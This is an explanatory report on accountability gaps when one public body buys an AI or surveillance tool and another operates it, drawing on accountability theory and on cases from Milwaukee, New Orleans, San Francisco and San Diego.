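# Oversight gaps when one body buys an AI system and another runs it

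## Who buys an AI tool, who runs it, and how does oversight fail between them?

Public bodies and hospitals in the United States buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from outside companies. The people who approve the purchase of an AI tool are seldom the people who use it. A city council funds a camera system, and patrol officers decide whose movements to look up. Hospital executives license software that flags patients at risk of getting worse, and nurses and doctors decide how to respond. In a federal department, one office signs the contract and another uses the tool.

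Governments also have one body buy patrol cars and X-ray machines for another to use, mostly without trouble. AI strains this arrangement more because so much about a tool is decided after the purchase, including who has a login, what data goes in, how confident the software must be before it raises an alert, and which other agencies can search the results. The buyer may not see any of these decisions.

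Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities acquire AI. Five of the cities could not build their own AI. The paper also cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that commercial vendors supplied over half of federal agencies' AI tools. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes public services also turning to outside suppliers, under purchasing rules that governments wrote for goods and basic services.

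### Purchase, operation and accountability

*Purchase authority* is the power to fund, approve or sign for an AI tool, or to end its contract. *Operating control* is the power to decide who uses the tool, for what, and with which settings and data. The vendor, which supplies the tool and often hosts its data, tends to hold some operating control too, since it can change a default or update a model without asking anyone.

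Identifying gaps in accountability requires a precise definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, court, parliament or audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition is not specific to it.

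Some scholars think accountability requires only reporting and debate, but Bovens sides with those who think that without a possible sanction the actor is merely supplying information. Publishing documents therefore falls short of accountability, because no particular body has to read them and respond. Bovens uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still win redress for people. The consequences can also come from somewhere other than the forum. An audit office can expose waste and suggest a fix but usually cannot enforce it, so parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the agency, and any of them can fail to act.

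An *oversight gap* exists when no single body both knows about a use of a tool and has the power to correct it. Suppose a police records clerk notices that agencies in other states are searching the city's plate reader data (plate readers are cameras whose software reads license plates and stores them for searching). The clerk cannot change the sharing settings. The city council could end the contract, but nobody has told it about the searches.

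### What counts as AI

Most work on public purchasing defines AI broadly. Johnson and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covers "any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Federal rules are similarly broad. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, except in national security systems. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the memo keeps a Biden-era provision that no system is too technically simple to qualify. This breadth makes sense because a crude risk score that nobody checks can do as much harm as a sophisticated one.

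City audits often count surveillance technologies rather than AI tools. San Francisco's law on surveillance technology covers software and devices whose main purpose is to collect, keep, process or share information about identifiable people. That definition can include a plain video recorder but arguably excludes a chatbot that drafts police reports. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) reports that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved use policy (a written rule on what a tool may do and who may see its data), but the total doesn't show how many of them contain any AI. Evidence about how cities govern surveillance technology is still good evidence about split authority, because the same bodies make the same decisions for both, but it is poor evidence about how much AI a city has.

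### Who holds which power

The table shows a common division of the work. Police arrangements vary by city, depending mostly on whether the city has a surveillance ordinance, a law that requires approval by elected officials and reporting for monitoring tools. Hospital arrangements vary even more, by ownership and size, so the hospital row is the roughest.

| | Who funds it | Who approves it | Who runs it | Who checks it |
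|---|---|---|---|---|
| **City police force** | City council, through the budget; also grants and donors | City council, where a surveillance ordinance applies; elsewhere often the department and a purchasing office | Police officers and analysts, on a system the vendor often hosts | City auditor or controller; courts, when someone sues |
| **Hospital** | The hospital or its parent health system | Executives, often on the advice of an IT or clinical committee | Clinicians, with IT staff managing settings | Internal quality and safety committees; outside regulators and accreditors for some matters |
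| **Federal agency** | Congress, through appropriations | Agency contracting officials, with advice from a chief AI officer | Program offices and their staff | OMB, which reviews lists of AI uses; the inspector general (the department's independent investigator); Congress's auditors |

Most bodies that check a tool write reports. San Francisco's controller can audit the police department's cameras but cannot switch one off. As with Bovens's audit office, someone else has to act on the findings.

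The federal government has the most overseers on paper. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups as of July 2025, though several of the ten mainly advise or coordinate. The Office of Management and Budget has also added new duties without changing the older division of power. Its memo on using AI and its companion memo on buying it, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), both provide that officials keep the authorities they already had.

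### Why governments split the work on purpose

Separating the buyer from the user is partly a defense against theft and waste. Bribery is easy if the person who wants a product also chooses the supplier and approves the payment. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that standard purchasing steps exist to speed up the work and prevent corruption, and one described her colleagues as "stewards of residents' tax money". A procurement director explained that price thresholds sort purchases by risk, with the most expensive getting the closest review. Price is a tolerable guide to risk for school buses, but one of the cities had run a generative AI pilot for $5, and that price did not reflect the risk of what staff might paste into the tool.

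Hospitals have another reason to let doctors decide how to use an AI tool. A doctor who must answer for a patient's treatment needs to be free to overrule the software, and an executive who dictated each use of it would in effect be making clinical decisions. Bovens points out that a forum, the body an actor answers to, need not be the actor's boss, and gives professional associations as an example. A physician can answer to professional peers who had no part in buying the tool and may never have heard of it.

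Elected officials set police budgets and broad policy but by convention stay out of individual investigations, because a mayor who could direct detectives could use them against a rival. British lawyers call this operational independence. The American version is looser and varies from place to place. One technology director told Johnson and colleagues that the city had historically given departments such as the police "a lot of autonomy in how they operate", to the point that they could buy technology without consulting the IT department. San Francisco's law exempts the sheriff and the district attorney when compliance would obstruct an investigation or prosecution.

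This last reason is a good argument against a council choosing whom the police investigate. It is a much weaker argument against a council deciding how long the police may keep the movements of every driver in town, because that is a general rule and involves no particular case. Departments that cite independence to oppose such a rule are applying the argument too broadly.

The split also creates a timing problem, because a buyer has the most leverage before signing but learns the most afterwards. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign contracts before they could access the vendor's system, and they often did not renegotiate. Once harms appeared in use, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. The interviewees were mainly IT, innovation and purchasing staff, recruited through personal contacts and mostly from larger cities, and no police officers or vendors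 took part. The study provides good evidence that the problem occurs but little indication of how often.

### The problem of many hands

Divided authority can make it hard to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong. The political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson argued that blaming whoever sits at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, and so does blaming everyone together. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted without ignorance or compulsion.

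*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines excuses that people in organizations offer, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If we accept this excuse from one official, we must accept it from every other, which would imply that nobody caused the outcome. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

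The other excuses, ignorance and compulsion, also fit cases where one body buys a system and another runs it. Suppose police stop a family at gunpoint because a plate reader misread one character and nobody looked at the plate itself. The council that paid for the system says it didn't know that officers acted on alerts without checking. The officers say the department gave them the tool and told them to respond to alerts. Thompson accepts neither excuse at face value. Ignorance does not excuse an official who should have known that mistakes *of that kind* were probable, even if nobody could have foreseen this one. "I had no choice" usually means that the official did not pick the range of options but could still choose within it. Here, an officer could have read the plate, and the council could have asked about error rates.

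Both are then partly responsible, yet the harm still seems larger than their two faults combined, as Thompson concedes. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility *void*, in which several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from *fragmented* responsibility, in which some people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Responsibility is fragmented in the plate reader case, and probably in most cases where one body buys a system and another runs it. Everyone involved is responsible for some part of the outcome, but nobody is responsible for how the parts fit together. Software can disperse responsibility further. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, draws on earlier research in which public-sector algorithms mostly shifted discretion among frontline staff, technical systems and management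 without removing it.

Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organization. They would watch for structural faults and either fix them or recommend a fix, and if they failed to, everyone would know whom to blame. They need independence, so that nobody can pressure them, but they also need knowledge, which mostly comes from being close to the people they oversee, and that closeness makes independence harder to keep. Thompson admits that the remedy adds more people, though with precisely defined duties. The supporting evidence is three large organizational failures, including the September 11 attacks, which Thompson offers as illustrations rather than as a test.

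Auditors in San Francisco found that the city had assigned no entity to monitor compliance with its surveillance law, which they said led to delays and gaps in oversight. They recommended that the city designate one with the authority and resources to do the job.

### Inspecting, or waiting for complaints

Thompson also observed that people who knew about a defect often lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power often did not know. Research on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies deals with how such knowledge reaches people who can act on it. Its best-known idea is the distinction between "police patrols" and "fire alarms" that McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) drew in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In patrol oversight, legislators inspect an agency's work themselves, whereas in alarm oversight they set up procedures for affected people to complain and respond when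 someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are often more efficient, so a Congress that holds few inspections has not necessarily given up control.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, examined when this works. A legislator can learn about an agency by inspecting it directly, from the agency's own report or from a knowledgeable third party. Inspection takes time and defeats much of the point of delegating. The agency knows the most but may not want to share what it knows, and a third party may have reasons to mislead. In their model, a legislature chooses between an existing policy and a proposed one, each a point on a line from 0 to 1, and may not know where the proposal lies. Each player prefers the policy closer to its ideal point.

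In an invented example, 0 means that police share plate reader data with nobody and 1 means that they share it with everybody. The council's ideal is 0.5, the current rule is 0.3, and the police propose a rule whose true position is 0.8. The council should refuse, because the proposal is 0.3 from its ideal and the current rule is only 0.2 away. A vendor whose ideal is 0.9 wants the proposal to pass, so it has a motive to describe it as a modest change. A privacy group whose ideal is 0.4 wants what the council would want if it knew the facts, so it can tell the truth. If the proposal were at 0.6 instead, the council should accept it, but the privacy group would still prefer the current rule and would have a motive to exaggerate. The council therefore needs to know something about who is complaining to use a complaint well.

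Lupia and McCubbins conclude that a legislature has abdicated if it cannot tell a helpful action from a harmful one, even if it keeps its full power to reward and punish.

AI makes the choice between inspections and complaints harder, because complaints depend on someone noticing a problem. A resident knows when the city fails to collect the trash, but a driver will probably never find out that an officer looked up their plate for private reasons, and a patient will probably never find out that an alert failed to flag them. For uses like these, oversight has to rely more on inspections, which depend on an access log, the record of who searched a system, when and for what stated reason. Governments are also tempted to cut back on inspections. San Francisco's municipal code requires the controller to audit departments' use of surveillance technology every year. The San Francisco Public Press'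 *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* reported a proposal to reduce the audits to once every five years.

### A three-step test

These ideas combine into a simple test for any arrangement that splits purchase from use. For anyone to correct a misuse of a tool, three things have to happen:

1. Someone must learn of the misuse.
2. The news must reach a body with power over it.
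3. That body must have a power it can actually use.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A council whose only remedy is to cancel the whole contract will rarely use it over one officer's bad searches.

Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real city, that staff misuse a search tool 100 times in a year. Someone learns of 60 of these misuses, and half of those 60 come to the attention of a body with power over the tool. That body has a remedy it can use in three out of ten of the remaining 30 cases, which leaves 9 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09). The other 91 misuses go uncorrected, even though none of the three rates looks disastrous on its own.

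Raising the chance of a working remedy, the weakest step, from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the result to 0.18. This step also has the most room to improve, since no chance can exceed 1. Perfect detection would lift the result only to 0.15, and perfect reporting to the right body would lift it to 0.18, while a remedy that always worked would lift it to 0.30. A city that buys better audit software while its council has no remedy short of cancellation is therefore improving the wrong step. However good the software gets, the result cannot exceed 0.3 until the remedy improves.

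Multiplying the figures for the three steps is exact if each figure describes only the cases that survived the step before, as in the count from 100 down to 9. If someone measures each step separately and multiplies the averages, the result can be far off, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose 50 of the 100 misuses are scandalous and 50 are quiet. The chances for the scandalous ones are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.36, and the chances for the quiet ones are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.006. The averages across all 100 are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so multiplying them still predicts 9 corrections. The expected number is about 18, nearly all of them scandals, and the city can expect to correct fewer than one of the 50 quiet misuses.

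## How does AI come into use without a purchase decision?

Someone has to know a tool is in use before anyone can correct its misuse. Officials usually find out when a colleague asks to buy it, because a purchase leaves a request, a contract and an invoice that several people have to read or sign. City staff can get AI without leaving those records. They can put a cheap subscription on a work credit card, open a free account, accept a gift, trade data for a license, ask another agency to run a search, join a contract that another government negotiated, or spend money from a federal grant or a private donor. Vendors also add AI to software that a city already owns, without being asked.

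### The full purchase

The best evidence on these routes comes from Johnson and colleagues' interviews with 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. When a city held a competition, its staff tended to follow six steps, including working out what they needed, publishing a request for proposals, comparing the bids and negotiating a contract before anyone used the tool. In an earlier IT purchase that one purchasing specialist showed the researchers, ten city employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three for a live demonstration. Some cities put every contract to a council vote, while others never involve the council.

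The process is slow, but it involves people from outside the department that wants the tool, including lawyers, purchasing staff and IT specialists. Purchases under a cost threshold or through another government's contract skip several of the six steps, so they involve fewer of these people or none.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the full process. Their interviews can't establish that share because nobody counted the purchases. A count would be hard to make. One employee told them that the city "has never purchased anything AI related", but colleagues there said it had.

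### Small purchases, free accounts and gifts

Cities let employees buy things below a set price at their own discretion, usually with a government card. Such a purchase skips competition and contract negotiation, so the city accepts the vendor's standard terms. In many cities, the purchasing department never sees it. An IT director told researchers that below a certain amount his office had little means to control "or even have visibility of what departments do".

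A threshold also applies to each purchase separately. If 60 employees of a city with a $5,000 threshold each took out a $20-a-month subscription to the same chatbot, each would spend $240 a year, far below the threshold. Together they would spend $14,400, and the city would depend on a vendor whose terms no lawyer had read.

A free account does not require even a card payment, so the finance office has nothing to notice. The same IT director recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that did not properly ask people for consent to collect their data. Free tools fall below any price threshold for review, even though staff who use them can give away residents' information or confidential city business, which the vendor could use to improve its models.

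A trial for a few dollars lets staff find a system's faults before the city signs a long contract. But it can also expose residents' data, so someone needs to decide what staff may type into the tool before the trial begins.

An AI system received as a gift does not go through the budget process, where a council would ask what it was paying for. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Palantir, a data analysis company that donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift". Such software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and an error can send officers to the wrong person's door whether or not the city paid for the software.

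Cities can keep free tools from bypassing review. One city in the study centrally reviews anything that involves an outside company, whatever the price. A manager there said that even a donation is "still tied to a scope-of-work and a contract".

### Another government's contract

Under a "piggyback" purchase, a city adopts a contract that a vendor already has with another government. This saves a small city months of work, and the tool has already gone through competitive bidding. But the first government chose the vendor for its own needs and under its own rules. A county that bought license plate readers to find stolen cars may have had no reason to limit searches by agencies in other states.

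Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not reopen these contracts to add their own terms. Several cities had begun to write AI-specific contract terms, but those terms never applied to tools that came in this way.

### Review by the IT department

A city can still catch an unusual acquisition if its IT staff review all new software. Every city in the study had IT staff who helped with technology purchases, but their power varied. One city let its police bypass IT, while another required every employee to "open a ticket" for an IT review before buying new software.

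Even a mandatory review may cover the wrong questions. IT staff usually checked whether software was secure, easy to set up and compatible with the city's other systems. They seldom checked whether its predictions were accurate or whether it would work on data unlike its training data. That is reasonable for payroll software, which either computes the right tax or doesn't, but not for gunshot detection software, which can run without faults and still send officers to investigate fireworks. In many of the cities, the IT review was the only check that applied to AI.

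Three of the seven cities had therefore set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wanted an AI tool filled out a form, and trained IT staff assessed the risks. Some cities had extra requirements for "high-risk" tools, such as rules for use, public reporting and monitoring after launch. Because the review did not depend on competitive bidding or a price, it could cover free and cheap tools.

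The review worked only if purchase requests reached the reviewers and the reviewers could refuse them. One city had built the review into the online system that handled all its purchases, and an analyst there was "pretty confident" of catching any AI. In most of the other cities, IT staff got involved only once a formal competition had begun. One director worked under a council policy that made the review a condition of approval. When a vendor told her that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere could not refuse a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

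These findings may not hold for small cities. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of under 200,000, although most American local governments are small. The cities are anonymous, so nobody outside the study can check the interviewees' accounts against city records. The AI reviews were also so new that some staff were still doing their first risk assessments.

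### Barter and borrowing in Milwaukee

Police in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, tried to barter for facial recognition software after years of borrowing it. The software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. In April 2025 the department told the city's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian board, that it was considering a deal with Biometrica. WPR's *Milwaukee police might trade 2.5M mugshots for facial recognition technology* reports that the department would give the company 2.5 million mugshots in return for two free licenses, one for its criminal investigations unit and one for an intelligence-sharing center run with the federal Department of Homeland Security.

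Like a gift, a barter deal bypasses the budget because the council has no spending to approve. The city gives the vendor data instead of money. Alan Rubel, who studies data ethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told WPR that mugshots are public records but that legal controls on their use weaken once a private company holds them. Emilio De Torre, whose civic group monitors the commission, said the photos would help Biometrica's other clients identify people from Milwaukee. The company replied that it did no work with immigration enforcement, but its reply did not identify its other clients.

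The commission also heard that the department had been asking other police agencies to run searches for it. Amanda Merkwae of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin recalled that this had gone on for two to three years. Borrowing access this way skips more checks than any other route. The borrower signs no contract and has no vendor, so even a strict rule on purchases or donations would not have covered these searches. In support of the practice, Inspector Paul Lough described a sexual assault case in which detectives ran gas station footage through the software, identified a parolee, and confirmed his identity with his parole officer before arresting him. The department said it used matches only as leads and never as grounds for an arrest.

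The Fire and Police Commission, which had once banned chokeholds and no-knock warrants, was the obvious body to set rules, but a 2023 state law called Act 12 took away its power to set policy. Under Wisconsin statute, the police chief now sets policy, and the city council may suspend or modify a policy only by a two-thirds vote of all its members, or ten of 15. The commission must still review the department's operations every year and may inspect its records, but it can only advise.

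The Wisconsin Legislature's text of the amendment shows that the council already needed a two-thirds vote to change the commission's rules before Act 12. The act did not raise that threshold, but it removed the one civilian body that could write police rules itself.

On May 14, 2025, 11 of the 15 Common Council members signed a letter to Chief Jeffrey Norman opposing the technology. Norman replied that any adoption would come with a policy to protect civil liberties. Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service's *Evers to veto a bill weakening Common Council authority over MPD policy* (2026) reported that 11 members were enough to veto a policy. But the members had signed a letter, not voted, and the department was borrowing searches without a written policy that the council could suspend. The council might have added a ban to a broader police policy, but it had never used its override power.

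The department kept using neighboring agencies' systems. In November 2025 the ACLU learned that it had done so in 18 investigations. Morales and Gutierrez report in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* that residents had expected the commission's five-hour meeting on February 5, 2026, to be about a draft policy. At the meeting, Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the practice was still going on. Lough replied that "as needed, right now we are using" it. The commission's vice chair, Bree Spencer, said she had not known this until then.

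According to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, police had begun logging their use of facial recognition, but the log went back only to 2024. Some council members seemed to have seen what Fung called a "draft of a draft of a draft" of a policy, but the commission had not. Merkwae testified that the ACLU had waited five months for records and was then told that the department did not track facial recognition requests in individual investigations. The ACLU then examined 16 cases that police had chosen to present to city bodies, and in a handful of them the police reports never mentioned the software. So the figure of 18 investigations could well be too low. Police also said that they had used the software only in criminal investigations, but according to Biometric Update's *Milwaukee police sink efforts to contract facial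 recognition with unsanctioned use*, they had no evidence for this.

The next day the department banned all use of facial recognition by its members and dropped the Biometrica deal. The police union objected that the ban took a useful tool from detectives working on violent crimes.

Throughout, the commission could inspect the department's records but could not change its policy. The council had enough votes to act, but members may not have known that the searches were continuing. In the end the chief acted alone under public pressure, imposing a moratorium by directive and calling it voluntary. A chief could lift it the same way. The department said it would keep the ban until it had finished a formal policy.

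The ban was still in place in September 2026, when *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reported that cases involving past use were still in the courts. The council has also grown more willing to use its power. In June it voted unanimously to change a police policy for the first time, over possible abuses by federal immigration agents (Jannene, 2026, *Council Uses Authority To Change Police Policy For First Time*). The change needed only a two-thirds vote. State legislators had passed a bill in March that would have required all 15 members to agree, but the governor's office said he would veto it.

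### Federal grants and private money

Councils often vote on grants, but *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) found in three cities that these votes could provide very little oversight. In Seattle, a council member came to a committee meeting and found drones on the table. "We didn't even know we owned drones," he said later. Someone told the members that they had approved the purchase two years earlier. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a center that would link all the city's surveillance systems. In San Diego, elected officials were only dimly aware that an agency they supervised had built and deployed facial recognition.

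The federal government cannot order local police to buy surveillance equipment, but it can offer to pay for it. From 2003 to 2014, the two largest Homeland Security programs that Crump describes awarded a total of $18.3 billion. Few programs record how much goes to surveillance rather than other equipment or training, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on surveillance. A local council that would argue for hours over a $100,000 item in its own budget has less reason to examine one that the federal government is paying for.

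Federal money can leave residents unsure whom to blame. The US Supreme Court has been more tolerant of grants with conditions attached than of direct orders to state and local officials, partly because it thinks grants keep lines of responsibility clear. The three controversies Crump describes count against that view, but Crump picked them because they were striking, so they can't show how often councils approve grants without understanding them. A 2014 White House review did find that local elected officials were frequently not involved in decisions about police equipment.

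In April 2021 Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department which police forces had spent its grants on predictive policing. The department had no "specific records" of which agencies had used a leading grant program for this purpose, according to Gizmodo's *Justice Department Kept Few Records*. The Markup's *Senators Demand Justice Department Halt Funding to Predictive Policing Programs* (2024) reports that when journalists asked the same year, the department could name only two police departments, in Newark and Alhambra. A letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2024) says that the department had funded such systems since at least 2009 and had admitted that it did not know how much it had spent on them. The senators demanded that the department pause the grants until it could ensure that recipients were complying with civil rights law.

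Police forces that take federal money may not discriminate by race, but the Justice Department could not apply that rule to predictive policing without knowing which forces had the software. In LLRX's *DOJ funding pipeline subsidizes questionable big data surveillance technologies* (2024), a scholar of predictive policing saw nothing sinister in a department that prosecutes crimes also paying for policing tools, but objected that it funded experimental ones without a basic assessment of their risks. A local council may assume that the federal government vetted a tool before funding it, while the federal government leaves the choice of tool to the local police.

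Cities can refuse a policing program when it is big enough for politicians to notice. In September 2026, New Orleans became the latest city to turn down a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*). Police can also raise money in ways that draw less attention, such as gifts from private foundations. *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026) reported that New York's police had paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

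### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans police also relied for two years on a surveillance system that the city did not own. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police detective Bryan Lagarde, runs a network of more than 5,000 cameras in the city. According to Bolts, the nonprofit buys and places the cameras, keeps the list of suspects and watches the footage from an office on a university campus. The police had only an informal arrangement with it, so the city had no contract to cancel and hardly any control over how the system was run.

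The New Orleans City Council tried to regulate facial recognition in 2022. According to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, which is sympathetic to the cameras, the city's ordinance limits police to still images, requires them to report each use to the council, and forbids them to solicit alerts from outside providers. Yet from early 2023 to April 2025, more than 200 of Project NOLA's cameras scanned faces in public places and sent alerts to officers' phones when a face matched one on a watchlist. At least 34 arrests followed. Police reported none of them to the council, and none appeared in the required quarterly reports, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*.

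Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance. The public learned the extent of the arrangement from a *Washington Post* investigation the next month. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that Kirkpatrick then asked the council to allow the alerts, citing the recent escape of ten inmates from the local jail, one of whom the cameras had tracked. Two council members drafted an ordinance to widen police use of facial recognition. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), one of them withdrew it in September 2025 after several postponements, leaving the 2022 limits in place.

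Those limits bind the police but not Project NOLA. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) in December, Lagarde said that some of the people he tracked were wanted by government agencies and that he had chosen others himself because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. He passed information to law enforcement when he judged it strong enough. Residents can't use public-records law to see who is on the list, because that law doesn't cover a private nonprofit. In August 2026, Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described facial recognition cameras as still monitoring the city. The council can forbid officers to act on an alert, but it would have to learn of the alert from the police, who had failed to report such alerts for two years.

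## What can a city council control after it approves a police tool?

New Orleans had a facial recognition law with a reporting rule, but its council heard nothing about two years of alerts. Some cities, including San Francisco in 2019 and San Diego in 2022, have passed broader surveillance ordinances that cover most monitoring tools. In both cities, the council has had firm control over whether police get a tool but much weaker control over how they use it.

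### How a surveillance ordinance works

In San Francisco, the process begins before a department spends anything. Staff who want to buy technology must certify to the city's contracting office that they have answered questions about whether the product counts as surveillance technology and whether an existing use policy covers it. If it needs a new policy, they fill in a digital form that produces drafts of the policy and of an impact report, which describes what the tool will collect and how it could affect residents. Both must go online at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, considers them, so that residents have time to read them and object.

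The supervisors then decide whether the tool's benefits outweigh its costs and whether the policy will protect civil liberties. If they think both are true, they adopt the policy as law, so a police chief can't rewrite it the way they could rewrite a department manual.

After approval, the department has to report on how it used the tool, whether the tool worked and what data it collected. Until December 2024, it had to report on each tool every year. The supervisors then amended the law to allow one combined report every two years.

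In an emergency, which the law defines as imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, a department may use a tool that has no approved policy. It must stop within seven days and send the supervisors a written account within 60 days. The supervisors may therefore learn of an emergency use weeks after it ended, a delay that is reasonable for a kidnapping but less so if police get used to declaring emergencies.

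The law also covers data from systems that someone else owns. On paper, it would therefore apply to searches borrowed from neighboring agencies, the method Milwaukee's police used.

San Diego's police follow similar steps in a different order, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved*. They write the use policy first and present it at community meetings covering every district where they plan to deploy the tool. Residents' comments then feed into the impact report. Both documents go to the Privacy Advisory Board, which has 90 days to respond, then to a council committee and the full council. The board can only make recommendations. The council authorizes a tool by adopting a "legally enforceable" use policy, under the text it adopted in 2024.

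The law also has San Diego's council review its authorizations every year. The council can then renegotiate, alter or cancel them, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a story from the public broadcaster KPBS republished by PANA, a local advocacy group.

### The San Francisco audit

In October 2025 the San Francisco Controller's Office published an audit of how well the city had followed its own law. The auditors checked the approval paperwork for one technology at each of 11 departments, half of the 22 that had approved policies. They also checked the yearly reports for one technology at each of 12 departments. They picked both samples for convenience, so the results can't give a compliance rate for the whole city. They also interviewed staff and compared San Francisco's rules with those of other local governments. The methods they list don't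 include checking access logs to see whether anyone followed the policies.

According to the city's own inventory, it had 53 approved use policies by August 2024. Of the 31 older technologies still without one, 22 belonged to the police, including GPS tracking devices and reconnaissance robots. The law required departments to submit policies for their existing tools by December 2019, but it also let them keep using those tools until the supervisors approved or rejected a policy. A department that never submitted a policy could therefore keep using the tool, though it risked a lawsuit.

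San Francisco's Committee on Information Technology, which guides departments through the process, blamed the backlog on thin staffing and the pandemic. The committee had received no extra money to carry out the law and had assigned one full-time employee to administer it. San José had four full-time employees and one part-timer for privacy and AI, and it sorts tools by risk before reviewing them. In San Francisco, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park had to go through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition.

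Many of the most sensitive tools never reach that employee. The district attorney has 26 exempt surveillance technologies and the sheriff has 22, together more than the whole backlog. Each office claimed its exemption in a letter arguing that published policies would help criminals avoid detection. The city defers to them because both offices perform county functions in California, and state law bars cities from interfering with their power to investigate and prosecute. As a result, GPS tracking needs an approved policy if the police or probation officers use it but not if the sheriff does. Voters also loosened the rules for the police in March 2024, when they passed Proposition E. The auditors suggested that the district attorney and sheriff still write use plans and reports but be allowed to keep the sensitive parts confidential.

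The police had filed six emergency-use reports. Four were on time, one was 8 days late and one was 45 days late. The department said that one of the late reports was its first and that staff had been unsure whether the law applied to the other incident. The auditors accepted both explanations. A bigger worry is that no one in the city keeps a central list of emergency uses, so the auditors could count only the reports that departments had posted on their websites. Only the police had posted any. The total of six therefore includes only uses that a department chose to disclose. The city likewise relies on departments to report the complaints made against them and what they did in response.

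All 12 yearly reports in the sample came in on time, but some contained almost no information, and a supervisor could read all of them without learning whether to renew a tool. The Fire Department's entire account of its drones was that "The technology has been used according to policy". The police report on gunshot detection gave the number of alerts but no analysis of how many were real, a figure San José does publish.

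The city's response was mixed. The Board of Supervisors rejected the auditors' main proposal, which was to amend the law so that scrutiny could match the level of risk. The board replied that the committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for consistency. These two claims seem to conflict. The auditors listed the point as contested and promised to return to it, since the law had changed after the period they examined.

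The city administrator accepted the other five recommendations. In September 2025 the administrator designated the Committee on Information Technology as the body that can write standards for departments, and the auditors closed that item. The auditors had also complained that nobody was checking whether departments followed standards. In response, the administrator promised only to determine by June 2026 whether the committee had enough resources and to ask for more if it didn't.

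Even a policy for every police tool would not have prevented misuse. San Francisco's license plate readers had an approved policy, but in June 2026 the city's police chief disclosed that federal and out-of-state agencies had "improperly" searched the plate data, according to Mission Local (2026). The police department's own audit had uncovered the searches.

### San Diego writes a law and then narrows it

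A controversy over the undisclosed use of streetlight cameras led to San Diego's 2022 ordinance. According to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), the city agreed about a decade ago to spend $30 million on the cameras, which it promoted as a way to tell residents about things like traffic.

San Diego's Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance gave departments one year to identify the tools they already had, hold community meetings and win council approval for each, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). That was far too short, and in 2023 the council voted unanimously to give them three more years, as StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego* reported. San Francisco's experience suggests that even four years may not have been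 enough.

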